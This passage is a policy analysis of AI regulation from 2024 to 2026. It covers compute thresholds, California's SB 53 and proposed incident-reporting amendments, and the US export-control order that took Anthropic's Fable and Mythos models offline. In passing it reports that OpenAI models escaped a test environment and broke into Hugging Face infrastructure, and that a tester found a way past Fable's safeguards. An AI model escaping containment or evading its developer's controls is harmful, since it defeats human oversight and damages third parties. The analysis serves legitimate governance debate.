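In July 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the best-known case against compute thresholds. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments had designed them would probably fail to reduce risk. When Biden's order adopted the 10^26 threshold, no known model had been trained with that much compute, so officials had no experience of what models of that size could do.

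Hooker argued that newer, smaller models often beat older, larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which had come out less than a year earlier and had more than 20 times as many parameters. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train. Hooker also stressed techniques that improve a model after training or let it use more compute when answering. If governments were going to use thresholds anyway, Hooker wanted the thresholds to be updated as the field changed and combined with other measures of risk.

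Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already addressed much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (May 2024). They accepted that compute is a crude proxy and proposed using it only as an initial filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, not to determine which safety measures a developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, took nearly the same position.

This answers part of Hooker's case. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, testing can show that it is harmless, and the developer has lost some time and money. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the second stage can't correct that error. Better algorithms will make such errors more common.

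### California's law and the change in LawAI's advice

LawAI's Arnold and Bernardo applied these ideas on April 8, 2025, when they responded in their own names to a request for comments on the draft report of Governor Gavin Newsom's working group on frontier AI. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, they agreed with the group that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable "at present" to developer-level thresholds, which select companies by characteristics such as size. They thought the particular challenges of foundation models came from the models rather than their developers.

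They worried most about keeping the threshold up to date. They listed several ways a compute threshold could become obsolete, including better algorithms, greater use of compute after training, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They recommended regular reviews and a regulator with enough expertise to carry them out. They also recommended a clause stating the law's purpose, so that an agency could not stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. They warned that California's lawmakers would probably leave out provisions for updating unless someone championed them.

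California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI safety law, in September 2025. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General adjust key definitions by regulation. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments removed this power and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology now recommends changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*.

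In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On September 18, Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked state officials to recommend changes to AI safety law, including a definition of reportable incidents that covered loss of control.

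LawAI responded under its own name with *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026). Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers have to report deception by a model only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI doubted that a developer could judge this with confidence. An AI agent could therefore escape and attack another company without the developer having to report it.

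LawAI wanted developers to report observable events whether or not anyone was hurt: unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or damage to critical infrastructure. They would also report near misses. The state's emergency services office could add categories of events by regulation, demand records and testimony, and examine the systems involved. Large developers would send the office quarterly reports on catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

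The recommendation most relevant to compute was to attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. SB 53, as published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires reports only on incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". It is not publicly known whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach used more than 10^26 operations. LawAI expected better algorithms to soon make models below that threshold more capable than the current frontier, so it wanted frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those still in training.

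LawAI's amendment only partly reverses the April 2025 advice. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Under the amendment, compute would still determine which companies have to report, but no longer which of their models matter. Arnold and Bernardo had also limited their preference to the present and predicted the weakness that the amendment tries to fix. The amendment does depart from the assumption that a law should follow the particular model. This makes sense for incident reports, because a company with a small, harmless model has nothing to report until something goes wrong.

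The amendment leaves a gap, because a company that has never started a run above 10^26 operations would have no duty to report, however capable its models became. A model like DeepSeek's V3, at about a thirtieth of the threshold, would not by itself bring its developer under the law. California's lawmakers acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Closing the gap would require another way to bring developers under the law, such as a power like the EU's to designate a model by its capabilities. Arnold and Bernardo had recommended capability thresholds to the working group as a complement to compute thresholds.

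State officials published their own recommendations in November 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced plans for wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, but did not specify whether the reporting duty would move from the model to the developer. It also called for baseline standards for "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would include companies that have never used anywhere near 10^26 operations. The Legislature had not passed any of this by early December. At that point, Newsom was planning an executive order to let agencies start preparing for the new rules early, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

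## Export controls from chips to AI models, 2022 to 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped a company from offering an AI model to the public, using export control rules that it had previously applied almost entirely to chips. Congress has not passed an AI law that gives federal officials that power. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents, but it does not give the state that power either. LawAI's 2024 survey had examined how broadly the export control rules might apply.

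### LawAI's analysis of the export rules

LawAI ranked export controls second in the survey, behind the Defense Production Act, and thought "new uses" of them for AI oversight were likely in the near future. BIS's control list already covered advanced chips bound for China, along with materials and machines for making them, but very little AI software. LawAI pointed to one narrow entry, for programs that train neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery.

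An exporter needs a license even for an item not on the list if it has reason to suspect the item will go into missiles, certain drones, or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or if it knows the item is for a military use. BIS has also used its Entity List against AI companies. In December 2022 it added some Chinese AI chip companies for their links to organizations that support the Chinese military.

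The broadest rule restricts what Americans do, regardless of what they ship. An American person or company needs a license to "support" foreign weapons programs, the military intelligence operations of certain countries, or the production of certain chips in China. Support includes "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these activities, so an engineer could break the rule just by giving advice.

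BIS can apply many of these restrictions through "is informed" letters. On August 26, 2022, it sent one to Nvidia, immediately requiring a license for certain chips going to China and Russia because it saw a risk of military use. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), such letters usually concern particular customers and often come before public restrictions. BIS published its general chip rule for China six weeks after Nvidia's letter. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received further letters about sales to China in 2025.

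Because the rules exclude published software, BIS has little control over a model once its developer has released the weights openly. LawAI considered two ways BIS might try to act earlier. The agency could decide that a model would help terrorists make biological weapons and forbid the developer from releasing it, or it could put dangerous weights on the control list and require a license to post them online.

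LawAI thought the main legal obstacle to either was the First Amendment. A ban on publishing something is a "prior restraint", the kind of speech restriction American courts are least willing to accept. Courts have held that source code can be protected expression, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. Those rulings are weaker precedents than they seem, because in the best-known case, brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one.

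LawAI suggested that the government might have a stronger case for restricting model weights than source code. Programmers can read source code and learn ideas from it, but people cannot read weights, which are a huge set of numbers that a computer uses to run the model. A court might therefore treat weights as a working part of a machine rather than as communication. BIS can already control unpublished, proprietary software much as it controls physical goods, usually without a serious First Amendment objection.

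This is a good argument about a model's weights, but it does not apply to a chatbot that runs on them. A chatbot's answers are ordinary text that people read, so a rule about who may use a model is closer to a restriction on speech than a rule about who may hold its weights is.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

LawAI's prediction came true within six months, when the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that BIS imposed a worldwide license requirement on advanced AI chips and on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would be exempt, a middle group could usually expect approval, and China and similar countries could expect refusal.

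BIS did not control open-weight models, which avoided the First Amendment problem that LawAI had described. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* points out. Guarding a model's weights is no use when anyone can download better ones. The exemption made the threshold partly self-correcting, because closed models would drop out of the rule as open ones improved. But it also allowed a Chinese company to remove American controls on closed models by publishing a more powerful open one.

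Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply in full. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime, and would write a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, and BIS planned to remove it formally by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Many accounts since the announcement call the rule rescinded, which describes the policy accurately but not the law.

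The informal withdrawal may have left some exporters unsure which older rules still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China need a license even when the buyer's office or data center is in another country (Tolomia, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, 2026). BIS presented this as an existing requirement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) took the guidance as a sign that American firms might have been making such sales for more than a year (*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China*, 2026).

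### Case-by-case sales to China

By then BIS had also relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The payment raises a legal problem because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for license applications.

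The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its export policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on January 15, 2026. Exporters still need a license to send the H200, or an equivalent or weaker chip on the control list, to China or Macau, but BIS now reviews each application on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse. Exporters must meet several conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States. Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues (2026) note in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* that the easier policy covers only exports from the United States, not shipments from other countries or transfers within China.

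The H200 has the same processing score as the H800, which BIS blocked in October 2023, but exchanges data with other chips more than twice as fast. BIS is therefore prepared to license a better chip than one it blocked just over two years earlier. LawAI had described BIS as quick and flexible in updating its chip rules, but all of LawAI's examples involved tightening them. LawAI does not appear to have taken a position on the H200 sales.

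### The order to Anthropic

The Trump administration's next major export control decision concerned AI models. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

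*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

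On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The controls on Fable 5, the model most customers had been using, stayed in place. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Commerce relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

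Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework at least "facially plausible", citing the deemed-export rule and BIS's power to act by letter. But he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to infer which powers Commerce was using. He also doubted that those powers extended to every foreign user. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examined the published text and was more skeptical.

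The government has a fair case that a model is an item under its jurisdiction. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the regulations, so Commerce did not need to put Fable on the control list first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it new to treat a whole model as controlled technology, because Commerce had previously treated only weights or source code that way. "Technology" also has to be information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not identify one. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might qualify for the exclusion for widely distributed software, but this looks unlikely because the public could use Fable but not copy it or pass it on.

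Commerce has a much weaker case that using a model counts as receiving it. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a "release", because it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside the rules if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown took this as evidence that BIS does not already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

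Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, so the copying depends on pooling a huge number of answers, and an ordinary user's access reveals very little. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a 2026 commentary on LawAI's website, argues in the context of intellectual property that distillation is not theft of the model because the model remains a black box to the person copying it.

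The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a determined expert can sometimes recover the source code from it. This comparison could also make it harder for the government to restrict weights. LawAI thought weights might be easier to restrict than source code because people cannot read them, but that also makes them resemble object code. Even so, according to the essay, direct access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein thinks weights are the cleanest fit for export controls.

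If they are right, Commerce's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom work directly with the weights. Yet those employees were among the first people Commerce exempted, at least for Mythos 5. A practical reason for this was that Anthropic might need the same researchers to fix the safeguards.

Rozenshtein also raised the possibility of treating dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as the export. An article in Just Security argues that existing law clearly allows this, because a missile schematic is equally dangerous whether an engineer or an AI system produced it. This is a better argument, and it does not depend on whether the user received the model. But it would support requiring a license for particular kinds of output, whereas Commerce restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters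 could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users, which the two sides disputed.

The military-intelligence rule also fits poorly with a worldwide order. Mayer Brown accepts that models with strong hacking abilities could pose a real risk in the hands of foreign intelligence services. But the rule names particular countries, while the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer. The order also placed no restriction on Americans, which undercuts a defense Commerce might offer, that a hostile service could hide behind a customer anywhere, since it could use an American customer just as easily.

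Section 4817 lacks that geographical limit but imposes procedural requirements. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the evidence of military-intelligence use and the standard Commerce would apply to other developers.

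Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered the procedural question at a July hearing by testifying that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. This is a reasonable answer for section 744.22, but it does not settle the matter for section 4817, which allows interim controls only on technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational. The members had asked about that identification. Commerce seems to have wanted the speed of section 744.22 and the breadth of section 4817.

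The government had other options, though none would have been easy. LawAI's survey mentioned an argument that providing access to a model could count as "support" for a prohibited use. That would avoid the dispute about releases, but Anthropic would have to know, or be told by BIS, that the access might help a weapons program or a military intelligence service. The government could also have tried IEEPA, but the Harvard essay described that option as even shakier because of the exemption for informational materials, which LawAI had flagged in 2024. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a temporary classification covering any model with specified abilities, so that other developers would at least know whether the controls applied to them.

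### The lawsuit and LawAI's response

No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, asking it to cancel the order and block its enforcement. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. ECRA exempts export control decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the case may well be moot unless Legion can show that Commerce is likely to do the same thing again.

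The order bore out LawAI's 2024 prediction more dramatically than the Diffusion Rule had. LawAI was also right that BIS could use an "is informed" letter to act on a model immediately. But it had expected the main legal dispute to be over the First Amendment, and most of the argument in 2026 was about whether remote access is an export at all. In its survey, LawAI had imagined BIS stopping a developer from publishing a model, not from selling access to one that remained on the company's own servers.

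LawAI does not seem to have published an institutional analysis of the order, but in July it reposted *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an article Charlie Bullock wrote for Lawfare under his own name. Bullock did not decide whether the order was wise, since that depended on how serious the vulnerability was. He objected that the government had improvised with "potentially legally questionable authorities" and had given Anthropic no due process. He expected more haphazard decisions like it unless Congress acted.

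Kessler's testimony suggests Bullock's worry was justified. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary testing framework, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only.

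Bullock preferred to start from the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that would require safety disclosures, incident reports and outside audits. He opposed the draft as written because it would override too many state laws, and he wanted it to include stronger federal powers. The bill's successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July. None of the safety provisions Bullock described in the original draft would have let officials stop a company from offering a dangerous model. If that draft had been law in June, Commerce would have known more about Fable but would probably still have had to use export controls to take the model offline.
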